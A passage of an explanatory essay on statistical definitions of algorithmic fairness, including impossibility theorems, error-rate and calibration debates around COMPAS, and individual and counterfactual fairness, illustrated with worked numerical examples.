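In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examined which of seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions can be met together. They found 12 compatible sets (seven pairs and five triples) to which no other criterion from the list can be added. Some of these sets, though possible to satisfy, severely limit how well the system can perform for one of the groups.

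### A total that depends on accuracy

These theorems concern criteria that are met exactly. Real systems violate the criteria to varying degrees, and a gap of one percentage point matters less than a gap of 20. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) therefore measure the size of the violations and how they relate to one another.

They assume that a score is globally calibrated. Among all people with a score of 30 per cent, taken together, 30 per cent must have the outcome, but the figure can differ between groups. They then measure two kinds of gap:

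- **Miscalibration** is the difference between groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome.
- **Imbalance** is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome.

Each gap gets a weight, which is larger where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, the weighted gaps satisfy:

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

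MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between a person's score and their true outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. The term in brackets is the difference between group A's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The benefits office's flags can serve as a simple score if each claim is given the error rate for its flag status across both groups, which is 75 per cent for flagged claims and 10.7 per cent for unflagged ones. The mean squared error is then 0.123. Group A accounts for 66.7 per cent of erroneous claims and 42.9 per cent of correct ones, a difference of 0.238. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference gives a total of 0.029. About 0.018 of this is miscalibration, because unflagged claims contain errors more often in group A. The other 0.011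 is imbalance, because correct claims have a higher average score in group A.

The derivation relies on covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let Z be the score, and code G as 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Elzayn and Goldin split the covariance between outcome and group into a part that remains among people with the same score and a part that the score captures. They then split the second part again, this time by outcome:

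Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G)

Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + Cov(E[Z | Y], E[G | Y])

E[Z | Y] is the average score of people with a given outcome, and E[G | Y] is group A's share of them. Combining the two lines shows that miscalibration and imbalance together equal the part of the association between outcome and group that the score does not reproduce. With a yes-or-no outcome and a globally calibrated score, this part equals the mean squared error times the bracket. So if both kinds of gap are zero everywhere, either the error or the bracket must be zero, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

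The terms in the total can be positive or negative, so a gap that disadvantages group A can cancel one that disadvantages group B, and the total may be small even when both injustices are large. Elzayn and Goldin point out that the identity does not make such offsetting morally acceptable. A regulator who cared about the worst single gap would have to measure it separately.

They tested the identity on four standard datasets, including COMPAS. In one experiment they trained four kinds of model with more and more information about each person. As accuracy improved, total unfairness fell, closely following the formula. In another they applied common fairness methods from two public toolkits, along with their own method of penalising imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to enlarge the other. They also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased total unfairness.

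Reducing one disparity does not always increase another. Suppose better income records allow the office to catch 90 per cent of errors in each group, with 30 wrong flags in group A and 15 in group B. About 92 per cent of flags are then right in each group. The gap in false positive rates falls from 10.4 percentage points to 3.1, and the gap in errors among unflagged claims falls from 10.4 points to 4.1. The selection rates also move slightly closer. The trade-off applies to systems that use their information as well as they can, and many systems could use theirs better.

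Accuracy here means how well the model predicts the recorded label. If the inspectors' records are biased against group A, a model can reduce the calculated total by learning the inspectors' mistakes, without reducing the real unfairness.

### Why a checklist is never complete

An auditor might respond to these conflicts by testing a system against a long list of criteria and accepting some failures. Smola and Smola prove that even a system that passes every test on a finite list could still fail another criterion, as long as the groups' data differ. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

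Suppose half of group A scores 10 per cent and half scores 50 per cent, while everyone in group B scores 30 per cent. Both groups average 30 per cent, so a test of average scores finds no difference. But if the office flags everyone above 40 per cent, it investigates half of group A and nobody in group B. An auditor could add a test at that cut-off, but in other data the groups could pass both tests and still differ elsewhere in the range of scores.

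The proof treats the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If the system meets every criterion, the arrow is at right angles to all those directions but still has some length, so a new criterion that measures along the arrow will detect the difference. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even if base rates are equal.

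Here, "criterion" means any comparison of averages that the data allow, including comparisons unrelated to a decision or to anyone's idea of justice. If women and men in the records differ in height, for example, some criterion fails. The theorem therefore shows that a checklist cannot prove that two groups' data are identical, which is much weaker than showing that every system treats someone unfairly. A short checklist can still answer a narrower question, such as whether a yes-or-no decision satisfies demographic parity, which requires comparing only two selection rates.

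Smola and Smola's experiments also make the problem look smaller in practice. They calculated which criteria would reveal the most about the data and measured how much difference remained after satisfying them. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria. However, these criteria were mathematical constructions chosen to fit the data, not the familiar tests an auditor would normally use. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people a system affects.

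### When the conflict weakens

Small differences in base rates cause small conflicts. Suppose that 22 per cent of claims in one group and 20 per cent in another contain errors. If the office catches 75 per cent of these claims in both groups, and 75 per cent of its flags in both are right, the false positive rates are 7.05 and 6.25 per cent. An auditor who ignored gaps below one percentage point would pass the office on all three measures.

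Smola and Smola give a lower limit for the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. With base rates of 40 and 20 per cent and a true positive rate 60 points above the false positive rate, these two gaps must total at least 12 points. If the base rates were two points apart, the minimum would be 1.2 points.

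Experiments by Bell and colleagues in 2023 had already suggested something similar. As Elzayn and Goldin summarise them, allowing small violations often made it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, especially with more accurate models. This is compatible with the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which states that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Someone has to choose the tolerance for what counts as close, and defend that choice.

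Applying different criteria at different stages can also reduce the conflict. Raghavan describes work showing that a score can be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. A flag will then usually indicate a different likelihood of the outcome in each group. Other researchers let an algorithm pass some cases to a person so that it can satisfy all the criteria on the cases it keeps. The theorems still apply to the whole process, including the person's decisions.

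A developer who puts predictive parity first can still try to reduce differences in error rates between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) describes a method that starts from calibrated scores and finds the decision rule closest to equal error rates, while keeping both flags and non-flags equally reliable across groups. This rule often performs almost as well as the most accurate rule that meets that reliability condition. However, using it requires knowing each person's group, and it may decide some cases at random.

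The conflict can disappear when outcomes are not simply yes or no. Suppose, in an example adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, that overpayments are spread evenly between €0 and €1,000, and the office knows only whether each one is above €500. It predicts €250 for the lower half and €750 for the upper half. Group A makes up 10 per cent of the lower half and 90 per cent of the upper half, but within each half the amounts are spread the same way for both groups.

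Group A then has much larger overpayments on average, and the predictions are far from perfect. But a prediction of €750 is right on average for both groups, and everyone who owes €600 gets the same prediction. Both are possible because the groups differ only in the one fact the office uses. The criteria conflict again if group A's share rises or falls steadily with the amount owed and the predictions do not exaggerate differences between amounts. The example is artificial, but it shows that a proof about yes-or-no outcomes does not automatically apply to predictions of amounts.

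The theorems also take base rates as given, although people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who weigh the burden of complying with a rule against the better treatment they can expect for it. Suppose claimants can choose whether to take care over their forms, and an investigation costs them €200 in time and worry. In group B, the office leaves alone 93.75 per cent of people with correct claims and 25 per cent of those with erroneous ones. A correct claim therefore saves the claimant, on average, 68.75 per cent of €200, or about €138. In group A it saves only €117, because the office wrongly flags more correct claims. The unequal error rates give people in group A less reason to be careful, which may help keep the group's base rate high.

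In Penn and Patty's solution, the institution first equalises the error rates, if necessary by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the consequences of a decision until the same share of each group complies. The base rates are then equal, so equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold.

The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. If compliance is consistently harder for one group, unequal consequences are unavoidable. Otherwise, equal consequences can work, although in some cases only by rewarding people for not complying. Penn and Patty compare the idea to means-tested benefits and income-based fines. If the groups were races, a larger fine for one would be obvious disparate treatment. The model also requires people to know the rule before they act, so it might suit tax returns or benefit claims, but a new rule cannot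 change a defendant's past criminal record.

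## Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

One response to the impossibility theorems is to accept that every realistic system is unfair to some group. Another is to question whether fairness ever required all the criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Hedden (2021) examines eleven criteria and rejects ten of them, including equal error rates. He asks whether a prediction is unfair to people because of their group, and treats how someone later uses the prediction as a separate matter.

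### People, coins and rooms

Hedden imagines a population in which everyone randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B, and an algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. Some predictions are wrong because the label gives only the chance of heads, not how the coin will land.

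Hedden puts 20 people in each room and assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
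| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

His argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair algorithm can violate it.
2. This algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to predict better.
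3. The algorithm violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

None of the other ten criteria is therefore necessary for fairness. The argument counts against both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because the algorithm it describes fails both Northpointe's predictive parity and ProPublica's equal error rates. The theorems cannot explain these failures, since the base rates are equal.

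Hedden's example satisfies calibration because a label of 75 per cent means the same in either room. This does not prove that fairness requires calibration, so Hedden gives a separate reason. If a score of 7 indicated a higher risk for one group than for another, anyone relying on it would have to draw different conclusions about people with the same score because of their group. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, which may also require an algorithm to ignore protected characteristics.

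Calibration can conflict with the ban on using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10 per cent coin and everyone in room B has a 30 per cent coin. The only way to give calibrated scores is to use the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the ban. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Wisconsin similarly uses separate risk assessments for women and men, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it made the scores more accurate.

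### Are rooms like races?

One objection to the second premise is that nothing happens to the people in the example, so nothing unfair could happen to them. Hedden replies that this concedes the algorithm is fair, and that adding payments for each prediction wouldn't have to make it unfair. He also thinks a belief can wrong someone by itself. For example, in 1995 a guest at a Washington club handed her coat check to the black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, and asked him to fetch her coat. Her assumption that he worked there was objectionable even apart from the request.

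A more serious objection is that rooms are not like races, because nobody has been oppressed for being in room A and being there does not affect which coin a person has. Hedden accepts this but says that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. He also offers a more realistic case, in which past injustice has made some loan applicants poor and a lending model gives everyone their correct probability of default. If the applicants then go into two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the model is not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

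This refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups. It leaves open a narrower claim about groups with a history of injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Lazar and Stone. They argue that background injustice can give people reasons to care about a model's unequal performance, even if those reasons would not apply in every logically possible world.

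Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, use whales to show that a condition can be unnecessary in general but still necessary for a particular type. If healthy whales of one type can be red, whales in general don't have to be blue to be healthy, but whales of another type might. The paper also distinguishes predictions based only on a person's own record from predictions based on what similar people did. Someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS had to use data about other defendants.

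They argue that judging someone by other people's conduct is wrong without a good enough reason, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. For example, a driver could object to paying more for insurance because other people of the same age drive badly. A large public benefit might justify such predictions, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equalized odds could then be necessary to justify them.

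Hedden's lending case partly answers this, because a lending model can learn from other borrowers without wronging anyone because of their room. Viganò and colleagues would have to explain why proportionate harm matters between races but not between random rooms, and the obvious explanation is the groups' history. Their argument also shows only that some criterion might be necessary, and they do not claim to know which one.

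A criterion can still be useful even if it isn't necessary for fairness. Hedden accepts that a gap in error rates may be evidence that an algorithm relies on group membership or has some other fault. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, forthcoming in the journal *Ergo*, Fleisher argues that the main role of all such criteria is to provide evidence. Auditors tend to treat a criterion as necessary, since they call a system unfair when it fails to meet the criterion. Developers who train a model to satisfy a criterion tend to treat it as sufficient. Fleisher argues that both are mistaken, and that what a result is evidence of depends on what people know about the system and its setting. On this view the theorems are less troubling, because evidence can point in different directions without contradiction.

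### Doubts about calibration

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) also challenges Hedden's case for calibration, on the grounds that people belong to many groups at once. Suppose that 30 per cent of claims with a score of 30 contain errors, among both women and men. The figure could still be 50 per cent among students and 20 per cent among everyone else. The score would then mean the same for women and men but not for students and non-students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Hu as concluding that only a perfectly accurate algorithm could be calibrated for every group to which people belong.

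*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard an ordinary hiring process as unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. For instance, an employer may find that references predict performance better for local applicants than for foreign ones. If this is not automatically unfair, adjusting an algorithm to reduce a gap in false positive rates need not be unfair either, even if it disturbs calibration.

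Whether a loss of calibration is unfair may depend on whom it harms. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We cannot tell from this alone whether the exam is unfair to men, because the errors might raise their marks, lower them, or do both equally.

### One threshold, different error rates

The coin algorithm made more mistakes in room B because the coins there had chances of heads near one half, which made them harder to call. This is an example of infra-marginality, a problem the legal scholar Ian Ayres described in 2002 in work on tests for discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel use it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* to argue against equal error rates as a measure of fairness.

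One can test whether an office applies the same standard to everyone by comparing people at the margin, meaning the least risky person it flags in each group. If it investigates people in group A at a 40 per cent risk but those in group B only at 60 per cent, it is stricter with A. Error rates also include people far from the cut-off, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group.

Suppose a benefits office flags every claim with a risk of at least 50 per cent. Each claim has a risk of either 10 or 60 per cent, and these estimates are correct in both groups:

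| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a 10% risk, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Claims with a 60% risk, flagged | 500 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 650 (30.8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 350 (14.3%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Two people with the same risk always get the same treatment, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. This is only because more of A's claims have a 60 per cent risk.

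The office could lower A's false positive rate to 10 per cent by investigating only about 160 of the group's 500 risky claims. A claimant in A with a 60 per cent risk would then have about a one in three chance of being investigated, while a claimant in B with the same risk would certainly be investigated. The office could instead raise B's rate by investigating about 185 people in B whose risk is only 10 per cent.

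Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining defendants whose risk of committing one is at least 25 per cent. Equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures by mistake, as its next sentence shows.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25 per cent and release some black defendants whose risk was above it. Much of the resulting harm would fall on black communities, because most violence is between people who know each other.

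They also challenge the argument that requiring equal error rates encourages decision makers to collect better data about a badly served group. In Broward County the predictions were about equally informative for both races. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76 per cent of the time among black defendants and 75 per cent among white defendants. The researchers then made the black defendants' scores steadily less informative by averaging high and low risks together. The gap in false positive rates closed only when the 76 per cent figure had fallen to 57 per cent, little better than guessing. A court could therefore equalise false positive rates by using worse information about black defendants.

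A false positive rate can also fall when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25 per cent. If prosecutors then charge another 100 black people who would not reoffend with minor drug offences, and the court releases them all, the rate drops to 20 per cent. The court still detains the same 100 people, and another 100 now have a criminal case against them.

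Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This treats people with equal risks equally if the estimates are right and a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. They acknowledge that different thresholds might be justified if, for example, detaining black defendants did more social harm.

### Error ratios as a warning

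Hellman, a law professor, accepts that error rates cannot prove unfairness but argues that they matter more than predictive parity. In her view, predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. How to treat someone depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be as well as on the evidence. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat and still recommend treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

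Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and calls equality between groups "error ratio parity". She illustrates it with invented parole scores for 100 Greens and 100 Blues:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffends | 60 | 16 |
| High risk, does not reoffend | 20 | 5 |
| Low risk, reoffends | 6 | 22 |
| Low risk, does not reoffend | 14 | 57 |
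| High-risk ratings that are right | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| Ratio of the two error rates | 6.5 | 0.14 |

A high-risk rating can be about equally reliable for two hypothetical groups, Greens and Blues, even if mistakes about Greens mostly keep them in prison and mistakes about Blues mostly set them free. In ProPublica's data, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

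Her argument begins with a legal system that convicts white defendants only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but black defendants whenever guilt is more likely than not. This is disparate treatment. One could also describe it as a difference in error ratios, since the courts accept ten wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction only if the defendant is white. Fairness requires weighing the two kinds of error the same way for each group, and at first sight a difference in ratios shows that someone has weighed them differently.

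Infra-marginality undermines that inference. The benefits office with a single threshold has a ratio of 2.2 in group A and 0.25 in group B, even though it weighs mistakes the same way in both. Hellman accepts this and points out that if police arrested the first 100 people they met, the balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals would look quite different from the balance among people they had strong reasons to suspect. She concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not amount to it.

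According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold a similar view. They think fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat unequal error ratios as initial evidence that such care is missing.

For Hellman, this evidence gives an agency reason to spend more effort checking its data and to avoid compounding an earlier injustice. Suppose black defendants are more likely to have left school early because their schools were worse, and leaving early predicts reoffending. A court that uses education to justify detention then adds to the harm those schools did. Similarly, a parole board might find that victims of child abuse reoffend more often. Even if the prediction were accurate, using it would penalize people for having been abused.

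Both reasons apply whenever groups with a history of mistreatment have different base rates, so an agency could see that they apply without calculating a ratio. The ratio also indicates how much the difference affects people who did nothing wrong.

### Where the risks come from

The case for a single threshold depends on sound risk estimates. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom use illegal drugs. Police arrest 120 of the users in the first district and 60 in the second. A model that predicts arrests and uses only the district would score everyone in the first at 12 per cent and everyone in the second at 6 per cent. If officials set a single threshold of 10 per cent for arrest risk, they would flag everyone in the first district and nobody in the second, even though drug use is equally common in both.

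The US Supreme Court recognised this problem in a 1970s case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state defended the law with arrest figures for drunk driving. As Hellman recounts, Justice Brennan doubted these figures because police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home.

Past exclusion can also affect estimates that contain no errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness", which arises because disadvantaged people have fewer of the characteristics that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would certainly repay a loan may have no way of showing it, because they live in the same area and have the same thin credit history as people who would default. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its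 predictions for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others.

Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that biased arrests can distort scores and that past discrimination helps explain differences in reoffending. But they do not think past discrimination makes an accurate estimate of present risk unfair, or that changing the scores would lead to better policy. Hellman thinks a court that uses such an estimate may itself be doing something wrong, and they could disagree about this even if they agreed on every statistic.

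The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued in 2016 that the choice between fairness definitions depends on beliefs about how well data reflect reality. They distinguish the quality that ought to determine a decision, such as ability, from the recorded measure of it, such as a test score. In the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", records closely reflect the quality, so fairness means treating people with similar records similarly, even if the results differ by group. In the one they call "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the quality, so any gap in their records comes from distortion, and fairness requires correcting for it, which brings the groups' results closer together.

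A university that admits the applicants with the highest test scores treats everyone fairly if the scores measure ability. If one group had worse schools but equal ability, the university passes on an earlier bias. The scores alone cannot show which is true, because nobody observes ability directly. Equal error rates do not solve this problem, because errors are counted by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, which are assumed to be correct.

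Researchers can sometimes test part of a worldview, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared patients' health care costs with how ill they were. Many gaps probably reflect both distortion and real differences, so it helps to estimate how much each contributes. Someone who accepts that two groups really differ may still think that an institution should not penalise people for the effects of injustice they have suffered. Better records would not resolve that disagreement, because it is a moral one.

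### What the decision does

How much a false positive harms someone depends on what happens to them after they are flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using COMPAS to offer prisoners services instead of keeping them in prison. A higher false positive rate for black prisoners would then mean that more of them received help they did not strictly need, which hardly seems unfair to them.

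Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 for moving from "formal" to "substantive" fairness. Formal fairness compares how a decision process treats people at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also considers the social conditions that made the groups different and how the decision affects people afterwards. In an earlier paper, Green and Hu wrote that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

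Green proposes two kinds of reform. One addresses the inequalities that produce different base rates, for example by improving conditions in neighbourhoods with high crime. The other changes the decision so that a high score leads to less harm, for example by reducing the use of detention before trial. The theorems would still hold, but they would matter less if the groups became more alike or mistakes became less harmful. In the benefits office, a flag could lead to a phone call offering help with the form. The false positive rates would remain unequal, but a claimant flagged by mistake would spend ten minutes on the phone instead of having their home inspected.

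Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, likewise argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. She adds that a type of risk cannot justify coercion if officials cannot measure it without racial distortion. Some campaigners go further and reject risk scoring altogether.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of decision makers, because they treat departures from profit maximisation as bias. By this standard, a bank that rejects reliable black borrowers is biased because it loses money. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them.

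Anyone who judges an algorithm by its effects has to decide whose welfare to count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would consider how a criminal justice algorithm affects a racial minority as a whole, including members it might protect from crime. Hellman replies that benefits to other members of the group do not determine whether the algorithm is fair to the people it scores.

Hedden does not think a calibrated algorithm is unfair merely because its error rates differ, but his practical conclusion is close to Green's. If the algorithm's use has unjust results, he writes, the best remedy may be to change social conditions or the way people act on its predictions. He compares this to a city that introduces a congestion charge and cuts income tax for low earners, instead of making the charge more complicated. However, a benefits office cannot change the tax system, and a judge cannot improve a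 defendant's old school. Meanwhile, they still have to decide whom to investigate or detain.

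## Fairness to individuals, across hypothetical changes and within small subgroups

A group average can hide how a system treats particular people. Some definitions of fairness are therefore based on what information a system has about a person, how it treats similar people, or what it would have decided if the person had belonged to another group. Others compare much smaller groups.

### Leaving out the protected characteristic

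The simplest rule forbids a system from using protected characteristics as inputs. Researchers call this unawareness, blindness or anti-classification, and it resembles the legal requirement that decision makers ignore race and sex. A bank can satisfy the rule by deleting the columns for race and sex from its data.

Other columns may still reveal what the bank deleted. These columns are called proxies, and the postcode served as one for the redlining bank. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives a less obvious example, a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own entry would not have hidden his preference.

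Ordinary prose can also reveal a person's ethnic or cultural background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 CVs without names, all listing English as the only language. They grouped the CVs into sets that differed only in a final section on community work and interests. Nine language models correctly inferred the candidates' backgrounds about 76 per cent of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, success ranged from 9 to 69 per cent depending on the model.

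Ignoring race can even create a disparity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical insurer that treats red cars as a sign of aggressive driving, although one racial group just likes red cars more. To put numbers on this, suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 drivers, 200 of them aggressive. Aggressive drivers have a 30 per cent chance of an accident and careful ones 5 per cent, so the average risk is 10 per cent in both groups. In each group, 150 aggressive drivers own red cars. So do 450 careful drivers in group A, but only 50 in group B.

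An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will predict a risk of 14.4 per cent for red cars and 7.1 per cent for others. The average prediction is then 11.5 per cent in group A and 8.5 per cent in group B, so group A pays about a third more for the same risk. If the insurer also used race, it would learn that a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in group A, and both averages would be 10 per cent. But it would then charge owners of red cars in group B about twice as much as those in group A, which unawareness forbids.

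### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define fairness as treating similar people similarly, which researchers call individual fairness. For every two people x and y, they require:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, which is zero if they are alike in every way that matters to the decision. Mx gives person x's chance of each possible decision, and D measures how much two people's chances differ. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two job applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 per cent chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 50 and 70 per cent.

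This would stop the bank from redlining if the distance between applicants depended only on income and credit history. The distance between two applicants with identical finances in different districts would then be zero, so the bank would have to give them the same chance of a loan.

The condition also rules out many ordinary cut-offs. If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their test scores divided by 100, scores of 69 and 71 are only 0.02 apart. Yet a pass mark of 70 would guarantee the higher scorer an interview and give the other no chance of one. To comply, the employer could raise the chance of an interview by at most one percentage point for each extra point on the test, so it would have to decide many cases at random.

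Individual fairness does not guarantee equal selection rates across groups. If most members of one group are far from most members of another under the distance metric, the system may treat the two groups very differently.

The main objection is that someone must supply the distance. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator might impose a distance or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also consider asking a panel of experts to compare pairs of people. But 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, so the panel could judge only a small sample.

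Using a formula to measure similarity takes less work, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. *Machine learning fairness notions* measures the difference in experience between two applicants by dividing the difference in years by the largest such difference in the data. If the largest is 20 years, applicants with six and ten years of experience are 0.2 apart. A woman who took four years off to care for children would then count as different from a man who started work when she did. An employer who thought the break irrelevant would need a different formula.

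*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) matches people from different groups on a few features chosen as "fair" and compares the predictions made about them. The idea came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's complaint that his Apple Card credit limit was ten times his wife's despite their similar finances. In that case, the fair features would be assets and credit scores. For people who think such features reflect past injustice, a second version of the framework shifts the disadvantaged group's scores by a constant before matching. Choosing between the versions means choosing between the two worldviews that Friedler and colleagues described, so individual fairness does not avoid that disagreement.

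### The same person in another group

Kusner and colleagues compare a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Working this out requires a causal model, which sets out what influences what. This is the model for the red cars:

**Race → Red car ← Aggressive driving → Accidents**

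If a driver's race had been different, the driver would have been just as aggressive and just as likely to have an accident, but might have bought a car of another colour. Race could therefore affect a price based only on colour, but not one based only on aggressive driving.

Let X be a person's recorded details and U the background factors that group membership does not affect, such as aggression. For someone in group A, the definition requires:

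P(D[G ← A](U) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D[G ← B](U) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

Both sides describe the same real person, who belongs to group A and has details x. The expression G ← B means setting the group to B in the model and recalculating everything that depends on it.

Suppose worse schooling lowers the scores of group A members on a law school entrance test by five points, whatever their level of knowledge. The school admits anyone who scores at least 158, and an applicant from group A scores 155. To apply this definition, an analyst first infers that the applicant's knowledge would earn 160 points without the disadvantage, then changes the group to B, and finally recalculates the score as 160. The school would have admitted the applicant with that score, so its rule is unfair by this definition. The school could meet the definition by using the inferred knowledge instead of the raw score.

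Kusner and colleagues applied counterfactual fairness to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and test scores. Even a model that did not use race as an input made different predictions when they changed students' race in the causal model. Two counterfactually fair models had typical errors about 3 to 4 per cent larger than that model's.

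These results depend on the causal model. If worse schools also reduced what students learned, their knowledge would depend on their group, and the law school would have to infer something that precedes schooling, such as aptitude. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments cannot generally settle which set is right.

### Is race a single switch?

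A deeper objection is that it is unclear what it means to change someone's race or sex and keep other things the same. In the 1970s the graduate school at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished when men and women were compared within each department. A causal analyst would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department.

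Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this separation misunderstands what sex is. They compare it to measuring the effect of being Catholic apart from Sunday Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but these practices and beliefs help make Catholicism what it is. They likewise consider the association of mathematics with men part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of it. Holding the choice of department constant may therefore remove part of what the analyst wanted to study.

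Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine Nora, a Latina woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage. To judge whether the bank would have lent to her if she had not been Latina, someone has to decide whether the hypothetical Nora keeps her income, neighbourhood and schooling. Different choices can produce contradictory answers.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible on its own. For example, changing the name on a job application alters how an employer perceives the applicant's race. People can test that change, but the reply doesn't settle which changes belong in the comparison.

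### Matched pairs and swapped names

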